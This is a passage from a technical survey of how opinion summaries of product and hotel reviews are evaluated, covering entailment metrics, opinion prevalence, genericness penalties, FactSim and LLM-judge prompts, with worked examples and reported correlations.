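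He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, looked for such weaknesses by deliberately damaging good news summaries and checking whether the scores fell. The faithfulness version of BARTScore did not penalise copying from the source, repetition or truncation. They also rebuilt the metric with T5 in place of BART, and found that each version was strongly biased towards summaries from its own model family. That bias isn't obvious in Shen and Wan's results, where BART's summaries scored slightly below those of T5 and PEGASUS, a similar model.

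Metrics can also miss negation, since "The rooms were not clean" differs from "The rooms were clean" by only one word. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, argue that language models underestimate how much a negation changes a sentence, and that metrics built on them have the same flaw. They fine-tuned an existing metric on negated sentences, which made it much better at detecting them.

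### Three scores for GPT-3.5's summaries

Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett adapted entailment to reviews more thoroughly. Their results are dated because they studied text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022, but their method is still instructive.

The experiments covered hotels with 100 reviews each, summarised one aspect at a time, and Amazon products and Yelp businesses with about 22 reviews each. A hotel's reviews were too long for GPT-3.5 to process all at once. In one workaround, GPT-3.5 summarised them in chunks of about 30 sentences and then summarised those summaries. In another, QFSumm, an extractive summariser, first selected up to 35 sentences for GPT-3.5 to summarise. In some versions, GPT-3.5 also sorted the sentences by topic beforehand.

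As before, *factual* means that each statement in the summary has support from at least one review. *Faithful* here means that the summary selects the most widely shared views, a meaning closer to weight.

Before the scoring, GPT-3.5 split compound sentences and removed phrases such as "The guests said". Both steps matter because extra words in a claim can lower its scores. Three of the twelve sentences entailed "The room was warm" with a score above 0.75, but only one did when the claim began "The reviews said that", and none did when it ended "and the rugs were clean". The rewriting presumably also removes phrases such as "most guests" or "a few reviewers", in which case the scores can't detect a false claim about how many people held a view.

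They then computed three scores with the simpler version of SummaC:

- **Factuality** is the highest entailment score for each claim, averaged over the claims.
- **Faithfulness** depends on how many review sentences entail each claim with a score above 0.75.
- **Genericity** is the average factuality score that a summary would get if summaries of other hotels or aspects by the same system took the place of the reviews. A high value means that the system says much the same about every hotel.

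The third score identifies systems that do well on the other two by writing vague summaries. The researchers also measured how common a summary's words were across all the summaries.

The same three researchers rated the summaries by hand, for 50 hotel-aspect pairs and for 50 products and businesses. The table shows the hotel results. Relevance means how well a summary keeps to the requested aspect.

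| System | ROUGE-1 | Factuality, people (max. 3) | Faithfulness, people (max. 5) | Relevance, people (max. 5) | Factuality, metric (max. 100) | Claims with five or more supports | Genericity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QFSumm alone | 19.2 | 3.00 | 4.88 | 2.30 | 91.6 | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| AceSum | 32.4 | 3.00 | 4.91 | 3.62 | 92.5 | 71.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5, topics and chunks | 23.5 | 2.85 | 4.86 | 4.60 | 82.1 | 41.0% | 0.78 |
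| GPT-3.5, QFSumm first | 25.1 | 2.88 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 87.5 | 52.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, topics and QFSumm | 25.2 | 2.86 | 4.83 | 4.32 | 84.7 | 44.4% | 0.74 |

AceSum has by far the highest ROUGE score, although the raters found all three GPT-3.5 versions more relevant. One of AceSum's summaries, about a Toronto hotel's rooms, includes the words "the bathroom had a king size bed and a sofa". ROUGE again favours the style of the references, so GPT-3.5 scores lower for writing "The reviewers found the rooms to be clean". AceSum also does best on the entailment measures of factuality and faithfulness, but only the genericity measure shows that it does so by writing generic summaries.

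ROUGE also missed the mistakes that GPT-3.5 made, which were mostly exaggerations. For example, one summary attributed a single guest's complaint about location to "a few reviewers" and claimed that the hotel wasn't centrally located, although other guests had walked to restaurants and shops.

Repeated summarising increased the share of unsupported claims in the topic-sorted version from 18.7% after the first round to 22.8% after the last. On the hotel data, the entailment scores correlated modestly with the human ratings (0.36 for factuality and 0.29 for faithfulness), while ROUGE's correlations were close to zero.

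### What the support counts leave uncertain

The percentages are less trustworthy than the rankings. QFSumm copies its sentences from the reviews, so at least one review should support each claim, yet the metric found no support for 8.1% of QFSumm's hotel claims.

The results for FewSum, the older system in the product tests, are stranger. The metric found no support for 76.9% of FewSum's claims about Amazon products, but in the sentence-by-sentence check by FewSum's own developers, only 22.8% of annotators' answers were "no support". Claims and sentences are different units, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves rated FewSum slightly higher than plain GPT-3.5 for factuality (2.74 against 2.63 out of 3, over Amazon and Yelp together), although the metric puts GPT-3.5 far ahead on both datasets. They agreed rather poorly with one another on these ratings,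 so the ratings can't show whether the metric is wrong about FewSum.

The classifier may miss support that a person would recognise. The researchers judged by hand 100 pairs that it had scored above 0.5 and gave them an average of 1.88 out of 2, so its positive results are usually right. Because they didn't check the pairs it had rejected, we don't know how often it misses support.

The counts have two other limits as measures of consensus. They count sentences, so one guest who complains about dirt in three sentences counts three times. They also ignore opposing opinions. Five complaints about dirty rooms among 100 reviews would put "The rooms were dirty" in the top category even if the other 95 guests called them clean.

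### Newer checkers

The classifiers have improved a great deal since then. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models trained on realistic factual errors that GPT-4 produced. They learn to combine evidence from several sentences, which SummaC can't do, and they match GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the state of the art. This model compares each summary sentence with the entire source and outputs yes or no. The summary's score is the share of sentences that pass.

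This removes the step that picks the best-matching sentence, but it leaves open what the answer should be when the source contradicts itself. If six guests call the rooms clean and one calls them dirty, it is unclear whether the reviews support "The rooms were dirty". A model trained on consistent documents has had few examples from which to learn how to handle such cases.

According to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), it is increasingly common to break a text into single claims and report the share that the evidence supports. This helps when a sentence makes several claims, but not with a sentence like "The rooms were dirty", which makes only one. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) used human judgements to train a model that weights existing metrics and combines them.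 The combination agreed with people better than the separate metrics did. They worked with question answering and dialogue, so their weights may not suit reviews.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) points out that most of these metrics assume the source and the summary fit into the model together. A hundred hotel reviews, for example, would be far too long for BART.

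*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested metrics on a task close to opinion summarization: short hotel "highlights" that a language model had written from descriptions and reviews. For each of 120 examples, it compared the metrics' scores with the share of people who saw an error. An older entailment classifier had a correlation of only 0.08, while a newer one trained on more data reached 0.67. A simple count of the words that a highlight shared with the hotel's description reached 0.63.

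The choice of classifier matters, and a result from 2021 or 2022 may be weak evidence about today's entailment metrics. But the researchers were checking facts, such as whether a hotel was near a shopping mall, against the hotel's description, and they didn't count subjective phrases like "a local gem" as errors. A hotel's description doesn't contradict itself, which probably helps explain why counting words worked so well.

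Anghinoni and Sanchez designed FactSim for opinions. GPT-4 extracts the pairs of feature and quality, turning "not fast at all" into (car, slow), and another model converts them into vectors. The final score is the harmonic mean of coverage and consistency, each of which averages the similarities to the closest pair in the other text:

FactSim = 2 × coverage × consistency ÷ (coverage + consistency)

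The hotel reviews contain eleven pairs: six for clean rooms, one for dirty rooms, three for noise and one for parking. If identical pairs have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, "The rooms were dirty" gets a consistency of 1 but a coverage of only 1/11, for a score of 0.17. "The rooms were clean" covers six of the eleven pairs and scores 0.71. Unlike SummaC, FactSim therefore gives a lower score to a summary that reports only the one dissenting opinion.

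But the result depends heavily on the vectors. If (rooms, clean) and (rooms, dirty) had a similarity of 0.8, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.69, and the advantage would nearly disappear. In Anghinoni and Sanchez's small examples, matching claims consistently scored higher than opposite ones. They also tested FactSim on real opinions, using Shen and Wan's ratings of Yelp summaries, but those ratings don't include faithfulness.

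*OpinioRAG* deals with disagreement more directly. One of its measures finds the review passages about an aspect and checks whether the summary's polarity matches the prevailing one, so "The rooms were dirty" would fail. Its separate measure of opinion faithfulness compares the claim only with passages of the same polarity. The same sentence would pass that measure because one guest wrote it.

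## Metrics that count how many reviews share an opinion

A popular hotel has so many reviews that at least one probably supports almost any statement a summary could make, so Malon wants each statement to follow from many reviews. His metric, opinion prevalence, uses a program to test whether each review implies a given summary sentence and counts the reviews that do. A guest who complains about dirt three times in a review therefore counts only once, whereas the support counts for GPT-3.5's summaries can count the same guest more than once.

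### Choosing a program to do the counting

The count's accuracy depends on the test applied to each review, so Malon first collected human judgments. He paired every sentence of the first human-written summary for each of the 60 Amazon products with each of that product's eight reviews, which made 1,920 pairs. Three crowdworkers judged whether the review in each pair supported the sentence, and the majority answer became the label. He called the collection ReviewNLI, after natural language inference, the usual name for judging entailment.

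The workers applied a fairly lenient standard. A review had to support most of the sentence, and they could draw obvious inferences. In one example they were given, a mother's delight with her daughter's tights counts as support for "these tights are definitely recommended". But a review that mentions only clean rooms does not support "The hotel room was clean and bright", because the rooms may have been dark.

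Individual workers agreed with the majority on 92.2% of their labels, about the same as in two well-known collections of entailment judgements. This figure slightly overstates their agreement, because the majority includes the worker's own vote and agreement among three people can't fall below 67%. A rate of 92.2% means that one of the three workers disagreed with the other two on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

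Malon then tested how well existing programs could reproduce the majority's answers. He chose the best cut-off for each program on 28 products and tested it on the other 32. None of the programs had been trained on reviews.

| Program | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| SummaC, comparing the sentence with the whole review | 0.80 |
| SummaC, comparing it with each review sentence | 0.73 |
| SuperPAL, which matches short statements extracted from both texts | 0.72 |
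| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.65 |
| QAFactEval, which asks both texts the same questions | 0.60 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported pairs that a program accepts and the share of unsupported pairs that it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.50, and so does rejecting every pair, although that would be right for two thirds of them.

QAFactEval accepted only 21.5% of the supported pairs. Malon suspects that it focuses too much on factual details. In Malon's example, QAFactEval turned a summary sentence about narrow shoes into the question "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?" The expected answer is a kind of shoe, which is the same for everyone who bought the product. The opinion that the shoes are narrow is in the question, where QAFactEval doesn't check it.

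SummaC did best without splitting the source into sentences, although that step made it work on news. *OpinioRAG* reports that these reviews average only about four sentences, so length is less of a problem, and a reviewer may spread one point over two sentences. At the best cut-off, a review counted as support if the classifier gave entailment a probability of only 0.04, so the workers accepted much weaker support than strict entailment.

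An accuracy of 0.80 is good for this task, but the remaining errors don't cancel out when we count reviews. Suppose the program accepts 80% of the reviews that support a sentence and wrongly accepts 20% of those that don't. In the hotel example, six of eight guests called the rooms clean, and the program would count 5.2 supporting reviews on average. It would count 2.2 for "The rooms were dirty", which has one, and 1.6 for the invented "The pool is lovely", which has none. These averages are in the right order, but with so few reviews the program would often count more support for the invented sentence than for the real complaint.

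Polarity errors would be even worse, because they count opponents of an opinion as supporters. *Key point analysis*, an older method, also counts the comments that match each point in a summary. When *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020) applied it to reviews, the most common error was matching a comment to a point of the opposite polarity. For example, the method might count a complaint about dirty rooms as support for the claim that the rooms are clean.

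### The formula

The formula starts from the share of reviews that imply each sentence and adds two corrections, which Malon calls masks:

Prevalence = (1 ÷ mn) Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

There are m reviews and n summary sentences. C(xᵢ, yₖ) is 1 if review xᵢ implies sentence yₖ and 0 if it doesn't.

- τₖ is 0 if the sentence follows from the mere fact of the purchase, such as "I bought a basketball shoe", and 1 otherwise. This removes statements such as "It is a shoe".
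- ρₖ is 0 if an earlier sentence of the summary already implies this one, and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could repeat the most popular opinion to raise its score.

The table applies the formula to the eight hotel reviews, assuming a classifier that makes no mistakes.

| Summary | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "The rooms were clean." | 6 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |
| "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night." | (6 + 3) ÷ 16 | 0.56 |
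| "The rooms were clean. The rooms were dirty." | (6 + 1) ÷ 16 | 0.44 |
| "The rooms were clean. The rooms were clean." | (6 + 0) ÷ 16 | 0.38 |
| "The rooms were dirty." | 1 ÷ 8 | 0.13 |
| "The pool is lovely." | 0 ÷ 8 | 0.00 |

This is a clear improvement on metrics that stop at the first supporting review, since "The rooms were dirty" now scores far below "The rooms were clean". The problem in the top row is that the summary that leaves out the noise scores higher than the one that includes it, because the score is an average and only three guests mention the noise, rather than six. Malon notes that cutting the least prevalent sentences can raise the score, so the metric is safest for comparing summaries of similar length.

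The summary in the third row contradicts itself but still scores 0.44. Malon noticed a few self-contradictory summaries in his own results and suggests using the classifier's contradiction verdicts to catch them. Conflicting opinions are common in some review collections. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* used a language model to classify film reviews and found that critics explicitly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films.

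The score also depends on how the writer divides the content into sentences. If only two guests mentioned both clean rooms and noise, "The rooms were clean, but it was noisy at night" scores 2/8, or 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the same content in two sentences.

Statements about how many people held an opinion score even lower. No single guest's review implies that "most guests found the rooms clean", so on a strict reading this sentence has a prevalence of zero even when it is accurate. Newer language models often write sentences like this.

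### Human summaries barely beat random sentences

Malon used the metric to score human summaries of the 32 test products, the output of several older systems, and summaries made of random review sentences. He also built a "greedy" summary for each product by taking the review sentence with the highest prevalence, then repeatedly adding the next highest that wasn't trivial or already implied, until the summary was as long as a human one.

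| Summaries | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.47 |
| People (three summaries per product) | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| QT, which copies sentences from popular groups of opinions | 0.20 |
| COOP, which searches for the best combination of reviews to merge | 0.20 |
| Random sentences (three attempts) | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Copycat | 0.18 |
| RecurSum, which organises opinions into a tree of topics | 0.18 |

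With eight reviews, a score of 0.24 means that about two reviews support the average sentence. A sentence taken at random from the reviews has the support of about one and a half on average, and one of those should be the review it came from. By this measure, the people who wrote the reference summaries were only slightly better than chance at finding opinions that customers shared.

This is good evidence that the references are a poor standard for prevalence, but it probably makes them look worse than they are. The crowdworkers who labelled ReviewNLI found support in 33% of the pairs, all of which used sentences from the first human summary, while the metric gave that summary 0.24. The masks account for some of the difference, and the ReviewNLI figure covers all 60 products, but the classifier may also have missed support that people recognised. The human sentences were also longer, averaging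 about 69 characters against 56 for the greedy ones, so a review had to agree with more in each.

Some systems scored higher when Malon had a model rewrite the reviews in short, simple sentences before the systems summarised them. Copycat rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and COOP from 0.20 to 0.24, which put both level with human-written summaries. RecurSum's score hardly changed, and QT and the random selections scored lower.

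Malon concludes from the greedy result that summaries with twice the prevalence of human ones are possible. This result is harder to interpret because the same classifier chose and scored the sentences. The method therefore selects sentences that the classifier wrongly rates as prevalent, along with those that express popular opinions.

His highest-scoring example, for a camera handle, shows how much this may matter. It has five sentences and a prevalence of 0.80, so the classifier found support in 32 of the 40 sentence-review pairs. Three of the sentences are fairly plain praise. Even if all eight reviews supported those three, the other two would each need support from an average of four reviews. One says that the handle is a bit heavy but very well made, and the other says that the buyer will use it with a camera that has an active stabilizer. It is unlikely that four of the eight buyers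 had that plan.

The plain praise is also a problem. This summary opens by saying that the writer can't speak highly enough of the handle and recommends it, although Malon describes the greedy summaries as nontrivial. A summary of a deodorant begins "A real find!" Under ReviewNLI's lenient standard, almost any satisfied customer's review supports such sentences, and they give a buyer little information beyond the star rating. A system trained to maximise prevalence would probably learn to write many of them.

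Having crowdworkers label the greedy sentences, as they had labelled the human ones, would show how much of the 0.47 is real. Malon did not correlate his metric with human ratings, because that would assume that people can measure prevalence. This objection is fair for hundreds of reviews but much weaker for eight, since workers can judge them one at a time and researchers can add up the labels. *OpinioRAG* goes further, arguing that its own count-based measures, which check whether a summary mentions the most frequent aspect and takes the prevailing side, are valid because of their structure and need no comparison with human judgements. But the structure can't correct a program that extracts the wrong opinion, and only people can tell how often that happens.

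*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* comes closest to checking these metrics against human judgement. Its support counts agreed only modestly with people's judgements of which summaries presented the most widely shared views.

### HIRO's penalty for generic statements

Hosking and colleagues looked for statements that would get undeservedly high scores from existing metrics on SPACE, which has 100 reviews for each hotel. "The hotel was a building" has a SummaC score of 99.9%. Malon's mask for trivial statements should exclude that statement, but it doesn't exclude "The rooms are clean and comfortable", which has a prevalence of 72%. The human-written summaries in SPACE average 44.3%, so a program that printed only the sentence about rooms for every hotel would score well above them.

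To prevent this, Hosking and colleagues measure *genericness*. They take each sentence of a hotel's summary, find the share of the same system's summaries of other hotels that support it, and average over the sentences. They then subtract part of the result:

Specificity Adjusted Prevalence = prevalence − α × genericness

They set α to 0.5 because they consider some overlap between hotels acceptable. The table shows scores in percentage points. HIRO is the version that passes all the selected review sentences to Mistral 7B at once.

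| Summaries | Prevalence, hotels | Genericness, hotels | Adjusted, hotels | Adjusted, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 44.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B without HIRO | 41.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 | 8.5 |
| People | 44.3 | 50.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| COOP | 46.1 | 63.2 | 14.5 | 3.7 |
| Copycat | 48.3 | 70.9 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| One random review | 18.0 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

On the hotel reviews, the adjustment works as intended. Copycat has the highest prevalence in the table, but it falls to near the bottom after the adjustment because it writes much the same summary for every hotel. The choice of α matters little here, since HIRO scores higher than Copycat at any value above about 0.1.

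The penalty still isn't large enough to solve the original problem. If a system wrote "The rooms are clean and comfortable" for every hotel, its genericness would be 100% and its adjusted score would be 22 (72 − 50). That is well below HIRO's score but above the 19.2 for human summaries.

For products, a randomly chosen customer review scores 12.3, higher than HIRO's 10.6. Hosking and colleagues included the random review as a lower bound, and crowdworkers clearly preferred HIRO to it in their human evaluation, which pooled hotels and products. A single review is full of specific details, so the metric subtracts little for genericness, but the review doesn't summarize what customers think.

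The adjustment can also change whether a system benefits from mentioning the noise in the hotel example. Suppose 90% of its summaries of other hotels mention clean rooms and 10% mention noise. "The rooms were clean" now scores 0.75 − 0.45, or 0.30, and adding the noise raises this to 0.31. If 20% of the other summaries mentioned noise, adding it would lower the score to 0.29. A summary's score therefore depends partly on what the system wrote about other hotels, which has no bearing on whether this summary is accurate.

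### FactSim: comparing pairs instead of sentences

FactSim avoids the trouble with long sentences because it compares pairs of a feature and its quality. Anghinoni and Sanchez instruct GPT-4 to use a single word for each half of the pair and to paraphrase where necessary. The similarity of two pairs is the cosine between their vectors, with negative values set to zero. With N pairs from the reviews and M from the summary, the two scores whose harmonic mean is FactSim are:

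- coverage = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(review pair i, summary pair j)
- consistency = (1 ÷ M) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(review pair i, summary pair j)

Coverage rewards common opinions, because a pair that six guests mention appears six times among the N.

Anghinoni and Sanchez tested it on the short sentences about a car, where ROUGE and BERTScore had given misleading scores. The reference was again "The car is fast".

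| Sentence | Extracted pair | Compared with the reference | FactSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The car is not slow" | (car, fast) | Same claim | 1.00 |
| "The car is pretty fast around the corners" | (car, fast) | Same claim | 1.00 |
| "The car is quick" | (car, quick) | Same claim | 0.84 |
| "The car is slow" | (car, slow) | Opposite claim | 0.76 |
| "The car is not fast" | (car, slow) | Opposite claim | 0.76 |
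| "The car is sluggish" | (car, sluggish) | Opposite claim | 0.53 |

Every matching sentence scores higher than every opposite one, which was not true with ROUGE or BERTScore. This is mostly because GPT-4 resolves the negations before any vectors are used. When the distinction depends on the vectors, "quick" scores only 0.08 higher than "slow". "Slow" also scores much higher than "sluggish", although both contradict the reference.

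The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than their values. A summary that called the car slow when every reviewer called it fast would still score 0.76.

Adding sentences to a summary can also raise its FactSim score while lowering its prevalence. Suppose the vectors worked perfectly, so that identical pairs scored 1 and all others 0. "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night." would get a FactSim score of 0.90. Adding "The rooms were dirty. Parking is free." would raise it to a perfect 1.00, because the summary would then cover every pair in the reviews, and one matching review is enough for consistency. The same addition lowers prevalence from 0.56 to 0.34. Anghinoni and Sanchez write that a good summary should leave out less relevant facts, but their formula does not reward doing so.

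To compare FactSim with human judgement, they used OpinSummEval's ratings of 14 systems. The correlations are Kendall's tau.

| Dimension | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect relevance | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Self-coherence | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.62 means FactSim ordered about 81% of system pairs as people did, and a tau of 0.27 means it did so for about 64% of summary pairs. It is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems but a weak guide to individual summaries. Among 16 metrics that need no reference summary, its average rank was 4.3 at the system level and 3.8 at the summary level.

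FactSim's correlation of 0.42 with readability is a reason for caution, because the metric discards the wording of a summary before scoring it and so can't measure readability directly. The correlation probably arises because systems that choose the right content also tend to write well. This may also explain part of the correlation with self-coherence, since the formula doesn't penalise contradictions.

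Anghinoni and Sanchez would like a collection in which people have counted the claims. They also expect their metric to work better with larger sets of reviews, where customers repeat the same claims more often. They acknowledge that some reviews are hard to reduce to pairs, such as one that says only that a three-year-old "fit into these perfectly". Unlike a single score, the metric lets a developer see which pairs had no good match. For one pendant, the unmatched pairs included (price, affordable) and (product, strong), which the summary had left out.

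### When the rare opinion is the important one

A summary that reflects what most customers think can leave out what a buyer most needs to know. Malon acknowledges this with the example of a product that catches fire. Such events are presumably uncommon, so a system that aims for prevalent opinions may overlook them.

Suppose an electric heater has 100 reviews. Ninety say that it heats well, 60 that it is good value, and two that it caught fire. The table compares a summary that mentions the fire with one that leaves it out, again assuming perfect classifiers and vectors. For the adjusted score, suppose also that each of the two favourable points appears in half of the system's other summaries, and that none of them mentions a fire.

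| Summary | Prevalence | Adjusted prevalence | FactSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It heats well. It is good value." | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| "It heats well. It is good value. It can catch fire." | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.000 |

Prevalence falls by a third when the summary includes the warning. The adjustment for generic statements doesn't help, because the most it can do for an unusual sentence is not penalize it. FactSim improves by 0.007, which a small change in wording elsewhere could easily outweigh.

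Less dramatic omissions have already annoyed people. According to The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), Amazon's automatic summary for a backpack with 21,315 ratings omitted more than 900 customers' complaints about its poor-quality straps. That is about 4% of the ratings, though presumably a larger share of the written reviews. A metric based on prevalence would favour leaving out the complaints, even though a hiker might well want to know about them.

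Some sellers had the opposite complaint. PYMNTS's *Amazon Merchants Give Low Marks to AI-Powered Review Highlights* quotes a consultant who objected that the summaries turned "a handful of negative feedbacks" into a consistent theme. Both complaints can be justified. A sensible summary would mention the minority's problem and say how many people had it, but doing so doesn't raise its score under the prevalence formula.

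Hosking and colleagues write that a single user's opinion should not appear in a summary. They were discussing Mistral's summary of a Maryland hotel, which included one guest's warning about loud parties over Memorial Day weekend. Mistral was given only eight of the reviews, too few to show how unusual the warning was. Still, someone about to book that weekend would probably want to know about the parties. One of their own annotators singled out HIRO's summary of another item because it was the only one of the pair to mention a high failure rate.

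Systems may already tend to lose complaints before anyone optimises a metric. In *OpinioRAG*'s tests of six language models, 79% to 92% of the generated highlights matched the experts' sentiment when the expert's point was positive, but only 45% to 58% did when it was negative. The bias may extend beyond reviews, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries of public debates represented minority opinions less well than others.

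Other ways of counting leave more room for criticism. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) compares the proportions of positive and negative statements in the summary with those in the reviews. If a quarter of the reviews are negative, a summary containing only praise is off by 25 percentage points, so leaving out every complaint is no longer the safest choice. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* has its judges count each distinct opinion once, however many reviewers share it, which gives the fire as much weight as the heating. But under either rule, a complaint about a dented box would count as much as a report of a fire, because these metrics, like those based on frequency, don't measure how serious a problem is.

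Malon suggests handling such risks separately. A developer could apply the metric to the negative reviews alone, where two reports of fire would make up a much larger share, or use an entailment classifier to search all the reviews for statements such as "It caught fire". The search looks practical for the heater, because someone would need to read only about seven reviews if the classifier found both real reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 98. With 10,000 reviews, the same error rate would produce about 500 false alarms, so the developer would need a stricter cut-off than the 0.04 that worked best on ReviewNLI. The search would also miss any danger that nobody thought to look for.

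## Language models as judges of opinion summaries

Prevalence and FactSim each build one idea of a good summary into a formula, and neither formula can give a report of a fire more weight than a complaint about a dented box. A developer can tell a large language model to do this in plain words. The model, called an LLM judge, then reads the reviews and the summary and outputs a score. Bad metrics are easy to make this way because a new metric requires only a written definition.

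### One judgement from start to finish

Siledar and colleagues publish their prompts in full. Here is what a judge receives when it scores the hotel summary "The rooms were clean." for aspect coverage:

1. A task description: the judge will see some reviews and a summary, and must evaluate the summary on one metric.
2. A scale from 1 (the summary doesn't follow the metric at all) to 5 (it follows the metric completely).
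3. The definition of the metric: the summary should cover the aspects that the reviews mainly discuss, and loses marks for missing one.
4. The eight reviews and the summary.
5. The steps: restate the metric, explain how far the summary meets it, decide on the extent, and only then give a single score between two markers, where a program can find it.

A sensible response would mention that six guests praise the clean rooms and three complain about noise, point out that the summary omits the noise, and give a score of about 3.

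To score faithfulness instead, the researchers replace only the definition. The new one penalises overgeneralising as well as invention, so a judge has a reason to mark down "The rooms were dirty", which SummaC would pass. To do this, the judge has to compare the one complaint with the six compliments, but the prompt doesn't require it to count them.

### From probabilities to a score

The usual way to compute the score comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. They found that one digit often dominates a model's answers, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and that models usually output whole numbers even when told to use decimals. Many summaries then tie. Liu and colleagues therefore weight each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

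score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two summaries:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.60 + 2.80 + 0.50 = 3.90 |
| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.15 + 2.60 + 1.50 = 4.25 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted score puts B ahead.

GPT-4 did not provide its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each summary and averaged the answers. Siledar and colleagues used 100 runs. With probabilities like those in the table, the average would typically be off by about 0.12 points with 20 runs and about 0.05 with 100. At 100 runs each, scoring all 416 summaries in SummEval-OP on seven dimensions takes 291,200 responses, and Siledar and colleagues left GPT-4 out as a judge because of the cost.

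Liu and colleagues tested the weighting on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings (SummEval-OP is named after it). The weighting raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4.

### Who writes the steps

In Liu and colleagues' G-Eval method, the developer supplies the task and the definition, and the model writes its own evaluation steps. The developer then adds these steps to the prompt for every summary. For the coherence of a news summary, GPT-4's steps were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear order, and assign a score. The steps made little difference, perhaps because most people would have written much the same ones. GPT-4's average correlation was 0.51 with them and 0.50 without.

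Siledar and colleagues wrote the steps themselves, for two kinds of prompt. OP-I-Prompt is the template described above, with one exchangeable part. OP-Prompts has a separate prompt for each dimension. With the aspect coverage prompt, the judge lists the aspects in the reviews and those in the summary, counts the overlap, and picks the matching score. A summary that covers about half of the aspects gets a 3.

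| Method | Who writes the steps | What a new dimension requires |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | The model | A definition and scale, from which the model writes new steps |
| OP-I-Prompt | The researchers, once | A new definition |
| OP-Prompts | The researchers, for each dimension | A whole new prompt |

With the small open model Mistral-7B as judge, OP-Prompts, which are tailored to each dimension, followed human ratings more closely than OP-I-Prompt only on specificity. OP-I-Prompt clearly outperformed G-Eval with Mistral-7B, but the two did about equally well with ChatGPT-3.5. A weaker model seems to need more guidance, though not necessarily guidance written for each dimension.

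### A pair of boots

Siledar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a summary of reviews of Frye boots. The summary calls them the most comfortable boots the writer has ever worn and adds that they take a while to break in. Three people rated its aspect coverage at 2.33 on average. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the aspect coverage score was 4.09 with G-Eval and 2.72 with OP-I-Prompt.

Both prompts contain the same definition of aspect coverage, so the gap must come from the other instructions. In the sample G-Eval response, the judge gives a 5, then justifies it by noting that the summary covers comfort and breaking in. The response doesn't address what the summary leaves out, and Siledar and colleagues say this is why the score is inflated.

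The order of the explanation and the score probably matters too. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score can't change it. OP-I-Prompt puts the explanation first. The sample response describes what the summary covers, lists durability, fit and appearance as missing, and then gives a score of 2.

That explanation contradicts itself, though. It first lists comfort and breaking in as the aspects that the reviews mention, then faults the summary for leaving out three others that the reviews supposedly discussed at length. The score is close to the human one, but a developer trying to find out what was wrong with the summary would have reason to doubt the explanation.

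### Reviews combined with product information

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* tests judges on summaries that combine a product's reviews, description and specifications, all of which shoppers usually see. A large e-commerce company supplied the data. The average product has ten reviews of about 18 words each, a description of 106 words, 243 words of specifications and 25 words of key features.

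There is therefore about twice as much product information as review text, which changes what faithfulness means. The example summary of a badminton racket is mostly about its weight, frame and shaft. A judge can check these details against a specification sheet, which seldom contains contradictions. Good results on this task are thus weaker evidence that a judge can assess summaries of conflicting reviews.

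Fourteen language models wrote the summaries, and the researchers compared the human raters' scores with those of five judges. Their Omni-Prompt is based on OP-I-Prompt but has a definition that can be replaced, while their Spectra-Prompts, like OP-Prompts, use a separate prompt for each dimension. Both tell the model to act as a specialised evaluator and attach a percentage range to each score. If a 4 meant covering 60% to 80% of the main aspects, for example, a judge would have less freedom in interpreting "most".

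The table gives the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the same seven dimensions as in SummEval-OP.

| Judge | OP-I-Prompt | Omni-Prompt | Spectra-Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

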